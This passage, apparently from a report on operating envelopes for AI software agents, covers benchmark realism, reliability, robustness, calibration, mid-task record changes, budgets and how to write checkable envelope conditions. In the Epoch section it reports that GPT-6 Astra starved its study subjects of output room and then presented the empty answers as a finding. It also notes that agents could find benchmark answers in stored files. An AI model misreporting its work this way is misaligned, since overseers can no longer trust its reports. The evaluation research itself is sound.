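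Half the sessions consisted of a single message. A third had at least three messages, and users often switched between types of task during these longer sessions. Someone might open with a feature request, ask how the existing code behaves, discuss a plan and then ask for a review. The first message averaged 31 words and later ones 16 to 19, while the average issue in the original *SWE-bench* (2023) has 195.

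A later message can take a session outside the envelope, just as an unfamiliar file can. For example, a user might ask for a bug fix, which the envelope covers, and then ask the agent to deploy it to the live site, which the envelope does not cover. Checking only the first message would miss this, so the envelope's conditions have to apply to each message and to what the agent has already done by then.

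The JetBrains researchers had three models label the same 100 sessions, and pairs of models agreed on 76% of the labels on average. They had no human labels to check accuracy against. Their labels also conflict with those in RealSWE. Slinko and colleagues count 55% new features and 39% bug fixes in SWE-bench Pro, while Kim and colleagues count 43% and 57%. Some of this difference must come from the definitions, since one scheme has 16 types of request and the other has three. Mislabelling on this scale couldn't explain the gap between 94% and 45%, so the main contrast between the benchmark and real use holds. A difference of a few points between two types of request probably means nothing.

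Slinko and colleagues then applied their labels to 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections. The SpecStory sessions looked most like those from JetBrains, but with more planning. Short instructions to run something dominated DataClaw, while SWE-chat had many requests to run things and to plan. These differences are to be expected, since the collections come from different products with different users. The researchers conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that benchmark builders should name their intended users and measure what those users do, which is much the same advice Musa gave telephone engineers.

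### Measuring the match

Slinko and colleagues describe whole sessions with what they call a Task Flow, which consists of three distributions: the number of messages per session (*L*), the task types of the messages (*T*), and the transitions between types (*R*). The transitions describe the order of requests, which an operational profile doesn't record. Two groups of users could have the same shares of bug fixes and questions but different transitions, for example if one group asks its questions before the fix and the other afterwards.

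Their TaskFlow Alignment Score measures how closely a benchmark's Task Flow matches that of the target users. For each of the three distributions, let *P* be the users' version, *Q* the benchmark's, and *M* the average of the two. The similarity *S* is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

*S* = 1 − ½ KL(*P*, *M*) − ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)

KL(*P*, *M*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × log₂(*P*(*x*) / *M*(*x*))

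*S* is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three similarities:

alignment = 100 × (*S*_L × *S*_T × *S*_R)^(1/3)

Suppose that half of users' messages ask for bug fixes and half ask questions, while the benchmark contains only bug fixes. Then *M* is 75% bug fixes and 25% questions, KL(*P*, *M*) is 0.21, KL(*Q*, *M*) is 0.42, and *S*_T is 0.69. A benchmark can omit half of users' work and still do fairly well on this component. The score is useful for choosing between versions of a benchmark, but it doesn't measure the share of real work that the benchmark covers.

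The researchers used the score to reshape SWE-bench Pro. A model split each problem statement into three messages that together contain every original requirement, which worked for 700 of the 731 tasks. They also added questions about how the repository's code behaves, each with a reference answer and a script that confirms it. They aimed to match JetBrains sessions with at least three messages. The original single-message tasks score 0 because the score multiplies three similarities and one of them, *S*_L, is 0. Splitting raised the score to 59.6, and adding questions in the best positions raised it to 77.8.

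Part of the remaining gap comes from tasks that nobody knows how to grade automatically, such as planning and code review. A benchmark that matches how often users make each kind of request will also include very few rare requests, including destructive commands. Slinko and colleagues recommend testing rare requests separately, much like the rare failures in the last section.

### The pilot on 700 tasks

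Slinko and colleagues ran four models on the 700 tasks, three times with the whole problem statement in a single message and three times with the three messages in sequence. Sending the messages in sequence roughly doubled the cost but had no consistent effect on success. Success rose for some models and fell for others, and most of the changes were no larger than the variation between runs. The researchers did no significance tests, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

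This is compatible with the RealSWE results because the split tasks eventually supply all the information, whereas the RealSWE tasks never supply some of it. Together, the two experiments suggest that providing information late makes a task more expensive, while leaving it out makes the agent less likely to succeed. This reading is plausible but not established, since the experiments used different models and different selections of tasks.

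The messages in the pilot were fixed in advance, but real users respond to what the agent has just done. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts, and interrupted it in a further 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users often supply the missing detail after a wrong attempt. That attempt counts as a failure in RealSWE, but in practice the user may correct it within a minute, with some irritation. Users who watch the agent can probably recover some of the 6.4 points this way, but the developer who left it unattended with the login bug could not.

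### Work without an answer key

Rewriting benchmark tasks is appealing mainly because it keeps the tests, which real requests rarely come with. Tests can't determine whether an explanation was clear or a plan was wise, and even for a bug fix, the developer often has only a feeling that the problem is gone.

Baumann and colleagues had a model rate the success of each SWE-chat session from 0 to 100. The average score was 73, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. But the collection excludes sessions in which the user gave up and discarded everything the agent did. The researchers calculated that if such sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the true average would be 59. Success is less certain in logs of real use than in rewritten benchmarks, although the requests in the logs are more realistic.

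People can also grade the work by hand, which is slow. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this with tasks its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. The researchers still count that as failure, because a person would have to find and fix the faults.

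Some of those faults would be hard to catch with an automatic test. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

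Six newer models were given the same kind of test in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met the employee standard. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Fable's score of 174 was a record for the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but that didn't mean that Epoch could hand its tasks over to the model.

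Epoch is one small organisation with particular tastes, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back. Epoch's set of tasks also changes as models improve. The researchers dropped a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Dropping such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the score then understates how much of Epoch's work the models can do.

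Success can also vary widely within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone on the company's research tasks succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models. These tasks presumably differ in difficulty as well as in kind, but the 54-point spread is much larger than any difference Kim and colleagues found by changing the wording. Makers drawing up an envelope should therefore probably divide requests first by the kind of work, and then by how much the user has explained.

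## Which other conditions change an agent's results

An agent's success rate can change even when the task stays the same. The harness may lack a tool the agent needs, a service may time out, or a colleague may edit a record while the agent is working. An operating envelope only has to name the conditions that make a large difference. Researchers look for these conditions by holding the task fixed and varying other conditions. Their results suggest that brief tool faults do little harm, while records that change during a task can do a great deal.

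### What a score belongs to

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. We can't tell from the scores alone what was compared. If both models ran in the same harness, with the same tools, grader and budget, the four-point difference is evidence about the models. But if each ran in a harness tuned for it, the scores compare two complete systems, and the better harness may account for the whole difference.

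The harness can affect an agent's results. It selects what to keep when the agent's history outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once. It also turns the model's output into tool calls, and may either repair a malformed call or count it as a failure. The inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, can also affect results, because the same weights and input can produce different outputs in different engines. One different action early on can then change the rest of the run. A provider's content filter may also reject a request before the model receives it, and a benchmark that checks only final answers will record the rejection as a failed task.

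Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to state what they are comparing, which components they fixed or varied, whether the result holds for one set of conditions or several, and which other results are comparable. An operating envelope needs the same information because its success rates describe a particular combination of model, harness and conditions.

Their position paper doesn't measure how large these effects are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes some figures in its collection of problems that researchers found by reading records of agents' runs. Adding missing tools frequently improved performance by over 10%. On one benchmark, overly strict grading had understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

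Researchers at Princeton found errors that could lower or raise an agent's score in their own harness for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, code and files. A missing software import made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The agent could also find the correct answers in a file stored with the task or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the fixes and the corrected scores.

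### Repeating the same task

Those scores come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used GAIA's 165 validation questions and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the 24 that contain errors. In the airline tasks, an agent serves simulated customers and a program checks the final state of the booking database. All the models used the same harness within each benchmark.

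Their measure of outcome consistency asks whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the task scores

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and so does a task that it never solves. Four successes in five attempts score (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and an even split scores 0. (The preprint used a faulty formula that gave every mixed task 0, so consistency figures quoted from it are too low.)

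OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provides a worked example. The paper describes five runs per task, but the scores in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* fit three runs of each task, or 78 in all. On that reading, the agent succeeded in 62 runs, which is 79.5%. It had the same outcome every time on 21 tasks and mixed outcomes on five. With three runs, a mixed task scores (1/3)² = 0.11, so outcome consistency is

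(21 × 1 + 5 × 0.11) / 26 = 0.83

These numbers also imply that GPT-5.5 solved only 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time, which is 69% or 73%.

The agent's results on GAIA varied more. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists its accuracy as 62.8% and its outcome consistency as 0.60. No task can have a consistency score below 0, so at least 40% of the tasks had mixed outcomes. Across all 15 agents, outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84.

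A weak agent can be quite consistent. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, succeeded in only 20.5% of its τ-bench runs but had a consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Consistent failures are easier to keep outside an operating envelope, because the makers can identify and exclude the tasks that fail. If an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same input, no boundary between inputs will separate the successes from the failures.

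Where they could, Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors in the hardware and other traffic on the provider's servers, which makers can't easily specify in an operating envelope. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The cost of a run also varied, especially on GAIA.

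Flawed tasks can make agents look less dependable than they are. Kirgis and colleagues read logs from τ-bench's airline tasks and found that, because of errors and ambiguities, the benchmark understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents could succeed in five out of five attempts. Flawed tasks can't fully explain agents' inconsistency, though. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty tasks, every agent's accuracy rose, but consistency did not reliably improve.

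An agent with a high success rate can still be inconsistent. Suppose an agent succeeds in 97% of its attempts. If it always fails on the same 3% of tasks, it solves all the others every time. If instead it has a 97% chance of success on each attempt at any task, it will succeed twice in a row on about 94% of tasks (0.97²) and five times in a row on only 86% (0.97⁵). An envelope should state whether its success rate is for a single attempt or for succeeding on all of several attempts.

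### Tool faults, changed interfaces and paraphrases

Rabanser and colleagues then disturbed the tasks in three ways. They made tools fail, changed the format of tools and data, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the requests. Each robustness score is a ratio:

robustness = success rate with the disturbance / normal success rate

Princeton calculates robustness to paraphrase by dividing the success rate on paraphrased requests by the normal success rate, and records any ratio above 1 as 1. In its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, for example, the normal success rate is 60.3% and robustness to paraphrase is 0.872, so the success rate on paraphrased requests is 0.872 × 60.3% = 52.6%.

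That looks like a serious loss, but if this benchmark had 78 runs per condition, it is the difference between 47 successes and 41. A difference of that size could easily be chance. Capping the ratio at 1 makes this worse, because lucky results don't cancel out unlucky ones, and the average across agents will fall below 1 even if the disturbance has no effect. The GAIA figures are more trustworthy because they rest on over six times as many tasks. These are the averages for the 15 agents, calculated from the tracker's scores:

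| Disturbance | GAIA | τ-bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool faults | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Changed formats | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Paraphrased requests | 0.82 | 0.90 |

**Tool faults.** The researchers injected faults such as timeouts, server errors and refused connections into 20% of tool calls. Their published pseudocode retries each failed call up to three times before it returns an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an error reaches the agent on about 2% of calls. The high scores are therefore good evidence that agents cope with rare, brief faults in a harness that retries, but little evidence about how they handle long outages.

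Rabanser and colleagues tested fairly gentle **interface changes**, such as renaming the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or writing "14:00:00" as "2:00 PM". The agents mostly coped, at least on GAIA, so an envelope probably needn't specify date formats. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test harder changes, such as a new version of a tool or a reorganised database.

**Paraphrases.** The paraphrased requests contained typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. With these requests, the average agent lost 18% of its successes on GAIA, and the four most accurate agents lost between 4% and 23%. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that casual wording does little harm to coding agents if it keeps all the information. The kind of task may explain the difference. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench leaves few valid actions to choose from, while a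 slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to a different web search. A code repository probably constrains an agent in a similar way to τ-bench.

GPT-4o may also have changed some of the tasks. In one published example, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but in a paraphrase it is to find the population of Paris. That is easier, and other paraphrases may have made their tasks harder. For now, makers should probably test changes of tone for an agent that does open-ended research, but they probably don't need to for a coding agent.

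### Whether agents know when they have failed

Conditions like these would matter less if an agent could tell when they had caused a failure. After each agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. They scored the answers in two main ways.

Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. If an agent reports 80% confidence on each of a hundred tasks and solves 80 of them, it is perfectly calibrated at that level. GPT-5.5 had a calibration score of 0.89 on τ-bench, which means its confidence and success rate differed by 11 points on average. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's models were generally the best calibrated.

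Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures. The score is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on τ-bench. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for finding the failures.

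Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA, at 79%, had the lowest discrimination score of all 15, at 0.57. That score is somewhat noisy because there were few failures to compare, but a developer couldn't rely on that agent's confidence to choose which answers to check. Agents also give these confidence ratings after they finish the work, which is too late for a gate.

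### Surroundings that change during a task

Most benchmarks keep the environment fixed while the agent works. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) presents office tasks in which a record changes after the agent has seen it. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment on a site that shows the session's location. On a later request, the software moves the session without announcing it. The original page remains available and shows the new location, so the agent can find the change if it looks again.

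The researchers ran 16 of these tasks with Claude Opus 5, varying what the confirmation step showed. With no extra information, the agent succeeded on none. With a reminder to check the location and a link to the right page, it succeeded on two, and it followed the link only once. When the confirmation step displayed the current location, the agent succeeded on 15.

In the other task, the agent approves an insurance claim under a policy whose limit changes partway through. The right amount is

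approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

For example, an agent may be processing a $900 claim with a $100 deductible when the limit drops from $1,000 to $600. It should approve $600, but it will approve $800 if it relies on the old limit.

| Model | No extra information | Current policy shown again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1/10 | 9/10 |
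| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0/10 | 5/10 |

Opus 5 looked up the policy again in all ten runs without being shown it, though it had hardly ever rechecked the clinic's location. The instructions may explain the difference, because the insurance task refers to the policy in force at the time of approval. But Sonnet 5 had the same instructions and applied the old limit in nine of its ten runs.

The experiments are small. Sonnet's improvement was significant in its planned test (p = 0.008) but not after a correction for all 12 tests in the paper (p = 0.08). The main clinic result remained significant after that correction. Gemini's improvement was not significant. More importantly, the record changed in both versions of every comparison, so the results measure the value of showing the new information. Measuring how much the change itself lowered success would require matched runs where nothing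 changed.

Even so, a team that relied on tests with fixed records could miss this kind of failure entirely. A coding agent might read a configuration file, work for an hour and then overwrite a change a colleague made in the meantime. The agent's envelope could require that nobody else edit those files during the run, or the harness could show the agent the current version just before it writes. Judging by the clinic evidence, showing the current version works much better than reminding the agent to check.

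### Token and time budgets

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and a harness usually limits how many an agent can use on a task. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by Folkerts and colleagues (2026) on agents that carry out cyberattacks in tests. The agents' performance rose log-linearly with the number of tokens across several orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount. For example, if an agent solved 30% of tasks with a million tokens and 45% with ten million, this trend would predict 60% with a hundred million.

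Those percentages are invented, but a maker could mislead customers in this way without changing the agent. It might test with ten million tokens per task and then sell a plan that stops at one million. Time limits can have a similar effect. Kirgis and colleagues report that small gains in efficiency can produce large differences in accuracy when timeouts interrupt runs.

A test with tight limits on tokens, time or number of actions understates what a model could do with more resources, but it's the right test for predicting how a product with the same limits will perform. An operating envelope should therefore state the limits that applied in testing. The evidence that performance rises steadily as these limits are raised comes from cybersecurity. The rate may be quite different for bug fixes, where an agent might finish long before it reaches the limit.

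### Conditions ranked by measured effect

The ranking below is rough because the studies used different tasks, models and units. It also treats each condition separately, although real users may encounter several at once. If the average losses on GAIA multiplied, an agent facing tool faults, changed formats and paraphrases together would complete about 78% of the tasks it completes without them (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.82). *ReliabilityBench* (2026) proposes testing repeats, altered requests and tool faults together, and does so with agents based on the older models Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

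The unranked conditions at the bottom may still be important. Budgets might well belong near the top, and permissions can determine whether a mistake wastes a minute or destroys a customer database.

| Rank | Condition | Measured effect | Quality of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Records that change during the task | Showing the new value added 0 to 94 points | **Not measured well:** small samples, no matched runs without a change |
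| 2 | Paraphrased requests | 18% of successes lost on GAIA, 10% on τ-bench | Fair for GAIA, but coding results conflict |
| 3 | Missing tools | Adding them often improved performance by over 10% | Fair, from separate cases |
| 4 | Success required every time | 6 to 10 points lost by GPT-5.5 on τ-bench | Thin: inferred from one agent's scores on 26 tasks |
| 5 | Changed data and tool formats | 2% of successes lost on GAIA, 8% on τ-bench | Fair for small changes, none for new tool versions |
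| 6 | Brief tool faults | About 3% of successes lost | Fair for brief faults, none for long outages |
| – | Token and time budgets | Steady gains with each tenfold increase in tokens | **Not measured well** outside cybersecurity |
| – | Inference engine | Different outputs from identical input | **Not measured well:** effect on success unclear |
| – | Permissions and access to live systems | No figure | **Not measured well:** none of these studies varied them |

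## How an envelope is written for a software agent

An operating envelope for a software agent is a list of conditions, and an input is inside the envelope only if it meets all of them. The makers have to phrase each condition so that somebody can check it.

### The formal definition

Let *X* be the set of all inputs that could reach the agent, and let *c*₁ to *c*ₙ be conditions that each input either meets or fails. The envelope is

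*E* = {*x* in *X* : *c*₁(*x*) and *c*₂(*x*) and … and *c*ₙ(*x*)}

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) defines an ODD in much the same way. It starts with numerical parameters such as speed and altitude, then adds conditions that rule out some combinations of values. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed. An agent's envelope can express this kind of dependency as an "if" condition, such as "if the request touches payment code, a developer must be online."

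Every added condition shrinks the envelope. If eight independent conditions each admit 95% of requests, only 66% meet all eight (0.95⁸). A condition is therefore worth including only if it noticeably raises the success rate or prevents serious harm.

Because a run can leave the envelope partway through, *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) counts a run as compliant only if every step meets every condition.

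The model, harness, tools and permissions make up the agent's configuration, *d*, rather than its inputs. A complete claim states that, in configuration *d*, the agent succeeds on at least a share *p* of the real requests in *E*. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the non-profit MLCommons, attaches such claims to a single deployment because they depend on the configuration. An agent with read-only access to an isolated test environment poses a different risk from the same product with passwords for live systems.

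A condition is checkable if someone can name the observation that would show it to be false. In the scheme of Hsu and colleagues, the claim that an agent never merges code is disproved by finding that its access rights allow merging, even if it has never merged any. Conditions can also concern permission rather than ability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that could get through a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to enter it at certain hours.

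*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) labels actions as permitted, prohibited or unspecified. The last label is realistic because nobody can list everything an agent might do, but a gate still has to let each input through or stop it. The cautious rule is to treat anything unspecified as outside the envelope, along with any input whose conditions can't all be checked in time.

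### Khlaaf's argument for a stated use

Before writing an envelope's conditions, the makers have to decide what the agent is for. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can assess the safety of a general model without a stated use, because the model has too many applications and each brings its own risks. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Khlaaf also thinks it would be unproductive to require evaluating a general model for every conceivable task first, and that assessors should take one intended use at a time.

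Khlaaf's version of the ODD has five categories. The right-hand column below applies them to the coding agent with the login bug.

| Category | What it covers | In the login example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application or domain | The area of use, such as health, law or finance | Software maintenance at a small company |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people whose data the system uses and people meant to supervise it | A developer who has left the agent unattended |
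| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise, such as training data, the model or an interface | A tool that can reach the live database |
| Protected characteristics | Race, age, disability and similar attributes | Little for a login bug, but a lot if the code screens job applicants |
| Assets | Data, money, equipment, people and so on | The customer database |

Assessors first specify the application. Khlaaf lists 17 areas of application, so specifying one removes most of the work. They then go through combinations of the other categories, recording each hazard with its trigger and likely effect. One of Khlaaf's entries concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training images don't properly represent some groups. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer. The assessors then score each hazard by severity and likelihood,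 add safeguards, and score it again.

The argument is strong for claims about harm, because the damage from a wrong edit depends on where the agent works, and no one can quantify the risk without knowing that. The argument is weaker for claims about ability. If the agent's success rate on each type of request is stable, the makers can measure those rates once and weight them by how often each user makes each type of request.

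The five categories are also better for finding hazards than for predicting whether the agent will succeed. They do not cover the size of the repository or whether the request states the desired behaviour, and Khlaaf does not settle how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard. For a software agent, they work best as a checklist for deciding which data and permissions to withhold.

### An envelope for a repository agent

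Take an invented agent that maintains a company's internal repositories. It fixes bugs, upgrades packages and writes missing tests. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that a person reviews before it enters the main code. Its envelope could look like this:

| Line | Condition | Observation that decides it | Test evidence that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
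| Languages | The agent edits only Python and TypeScript files | File types, checked in the finished change | A success rate for each language, from 200 tasks in each |
| Repository size | At most 300,000 lines, with tests that finish within ten minutes | A line count and a trial run of the tests | Tasks from 40 repositories, ten of them close to the limits |
| Request types | Bug fixes, minor package upgrades and new tests | A model's label, which the user can correct | A success rate for each type, and a count of wrong labels |
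| Information | The user has stated the desired behaviour before the first edit | A model's reading of the request and any reply | The same tasks with and without this information |
| Tools | File search, editor and test runner only | The harness's tool list, compared with the approved list | All test runs used this list, some with injected faults |
| Permissions | Read one repository and write to one new branch, with no passwords and no live systems | The settings of the agent's access token | Deliberate attempts to go further, all of which the system refused |
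| Session length | At most 60 minutes, two million tokens and five user messages | A clock and two counters | Test runs under the same limits, including five-message sessions |
| Versions | One named model and one named harness release | Version numbers, recorded at the start | Every result above comes from this pair |
| Fallback | Ask once if information is missing; hand other outside requests to a person; if a condition fails mid-run, stop and save the branch | The session log | Requests from outside the envelope, with a count of correct responses |

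The permissions line resembles the restrictions on a real product, an agent from the code-hosting company GitHub that picks up tasks and opens pull requests. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent can't reach other repositories, can push to only one branch, and works in a temporary environment behind a firewall. A separate branch also lets colleagues keep editing the main code without changing the agent's files while it works.

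GitHub is vaguer about languages, warning that the agent may struggle with "obscure programming languages" and that quality depends on how much training data exists for a language. A developer with a Fortran repository can't tell whether the agent is suitable. They could tell from the invented envelope, though it is probably stricter than it needs to be.

The information line was the hardest to write. GitHub advises users to supply a clear description of the problem and complete acceptance criteria. Judging by the SWE-chat requests, requiring both in the first message would exclude nearly everyone, so the envelope requires them only by the time of the first edit. A request like "Login is broken again, please fix" can start outside the envelope and enter it when the developer answers a question.

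The evidence also has to match the claim. GitHub tests its agents on tasks from public repositories and on synthetic scenarios, without real user queries or customer code. This protects customers' privacy, but a company that wants evidence about its internal repositories has to produce it itself, for example by rerunning the agent on bugs its developers have already fixed.

The fallback describes what happens when a condition on inputs fails, so it isn't itself a condition on inputs. It needs its own evidence because ordinary test tasks never trigger it.

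Hsu and colleagues give a similar example for a bank's coding agent and add a list of prohibited actions: merging, deploying, changing access controls or the build pipeline, and reading secrets. They also explicitly exclude customer-facing systems. Listing the prohibitions helps because a reader who sees only "may open pull requests" might assume that merging a small one is fine.

Completing the table doesn't give anyone permission to run the agent. *AI-GRACE* (2026) separates technical support for an envelope from legal and organisational permission and from an accountable person's decision to accept the remaining risk, and stresses that none of these establishes the others.

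### Conditions that need judgement

Software can check many of an envelope's limits on its own by counting lines of code, comparing two lists or reading a clock. In a GitHub preview feature for automating repository work, each workflow file begins with settings that software enforces. They cover when the agent runs, its permissions and tools, the changes it may write and the amount it may spend, which is $10 per run by default. GitHub Next's *Frontmatter* lists further settings, including a time limit. The rest of the file contains instructions in ordinary language, which the agent has to interpret.

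"Make only routine changes" would have to go in the agent's instructions, where it would have about as much force as the warnings in Tesla's manual. The makers could replace "routine" with something measurable, such as a change of under 100 lines that leaves the database structure alone. That rule is easy to enforce, but it would allow a one-line change to a tax rate, which isn't routine, and block renaming a function in 400 places, which usually is.

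The makers could instead keep the word, add a dozen examples on each side of the boundary, and let a person or a model decide where each input falls. They would then need to measure how often two judges agree. The models that labelled the JetBrains messages with 16 types agreed only about three-quarters of the time. Agreement on a single boundary should be higher, because many of those types fall on the same side of it.

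Judging the finished change is often easier than judging the request. Software can count the lines in a change only after the agent has written it. Because the repository agent works on its own branch, software can inspect the result before anyone merges it. If a harmless-looking request has led the agent to edit payment code, the harness can block the pull request, and the company loses only the cost of the run.

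Checking some conditions, such as "a person approves every merge", takes more than confirming that the log records an approval. Hsu and colleagues want the log to show that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. They class the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply if reviewers accept everything by reflex. They also suggest inserting harmless but wrong proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

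### Writing from intention

The repository envelope mostly records what its makers intended the agent to do. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) offers a template for writing down such intentions, modelled on what a manager would tell a new employee. It covers the agent's mission, the systems and people it deals with, the scope of its authority, the information it works from, and how someone confirms that a job is done. In one example, an agent that looks after factory equipment may halt a machine but needs a manager's approval to restart it.

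Someone who writes an envelope this way can rule out events that have never happened, which nobody can do from logs alone. But it's easy to write down an intention that nobody can check. For example, Park's travel-booking agent should show "senior-level professionalism", which no observation could confirm or refute, although its authority to make temporary bookings within the company's limits can be checked. Park supports the template with two conceptual case studies and no measurements, so we don't know whether it helps people write better envelopes.

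### Deriving the boundary from data

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, work in the opposite direction, starting from records of the conditions a system has operated in and calculating a boundary around them. Their method places a small hill, called a kernel, on each record and counts a new point as inside the boundary if the hills are high enough there. The obvious alternative, drawing the smallest convex shape around all the records, would also enclose any gaps between them, including combinations of conditions that may be dangerous.

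1. **Sort the records.** Each record is a point with *n* numerical values. The team labels points as inside or outside the intended domain, sets some of the inside points aside for later, and merges near-duplicates. The remaining *N* inside points are the anchors.

2. **Place a kernel on each anchor.** The kernel's height at a new point *x* depends on how far *x* is from the anchor *a* in each dimension *k*:

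   height = exp(−½ × Σₖ (*x*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² / *v*ₖ)

The height is 1 at the anchor. In one dimension it falls to 0.61 at a distance of √*v* and to 0.14 at twice that distance.

3. **Set the widths.** Let *m* be the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and *g*ₖ the gap between this anchor and its nearest neighbour in dimension *k*. Apart from a tiny minimum value,

   *v*ₖ = *m*² × ln(*N*) × exp(−*g*ₖ / *m*)

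   Anchors in crowded regions therefore get wide kernels, and isolated anchors get narrow ones.

4. **Combine the kernels.** The affinity of *x* is 1 minus the product of (1 − height) over all anchors. Two kernels with heights of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

5. **Push out the known outside points.** If any of them has an affinity above a chosen limit, the software shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it and checks again, until all of them are below the limit.

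6. **Choose the threshold.** The team decides what share of genuine inside points it can afford to exclude, say 10%, and uses the points set aside in the first step to find the matching affinity. Any new point at or above that affinity is inside.

The researchers tried this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres (622,110 anchors) and one for horizontal manoeuvres (385,925 anchors). They knew the true domain, so they could check the derived boundary against it with a million test points. Over 99% of the points that the method placed inside the boundary were in the true domain. But with the threshold set to exclude 10%, the boundary included only 59% of the points in the true domain for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain.

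The kernels handled gaps much better than the convex shape did. On test points from a region cut out of the vertical domain, the convex shape wrongly included 55% and the kernels 4%. The kernels' share fell to about 0.6% once the method had examples from that region to exclude.

Christensen and colleagues say that the boundary shows where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. A dangerous condition falls inside the boundary if pilots have often flown in it. They intend the method to support experts who write ODDs by hand.

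For a software agent, the method could apply to the numerical lines of the envelope, such as repository size and test duration. It might show that the agent can handle large repositories or slow tests but not both together, which the envelope's author could easily miss.

Free text is much harder because the method needs numbers with meaningful distances between them. The makers could convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model calculates so that similar texts end up close together. But similar texts can describe very different tasks. "Delete the test database" and "delete the live database" would probably have similar embeddings. Embeddings also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the method was already sensitive to kernel width with five. In a test with sparse five-dimensional data and a fixed threshold, the derived and true regions overlapped by at most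 3% with the standard kernel width, and by up to 59% with a narrower one. (Overlap is the volume the regions share, divided by the volume they cover together.) Choosing the threshold from data keeps the share of wrongly excluded points on target, but it doesn't correct the region's shape.

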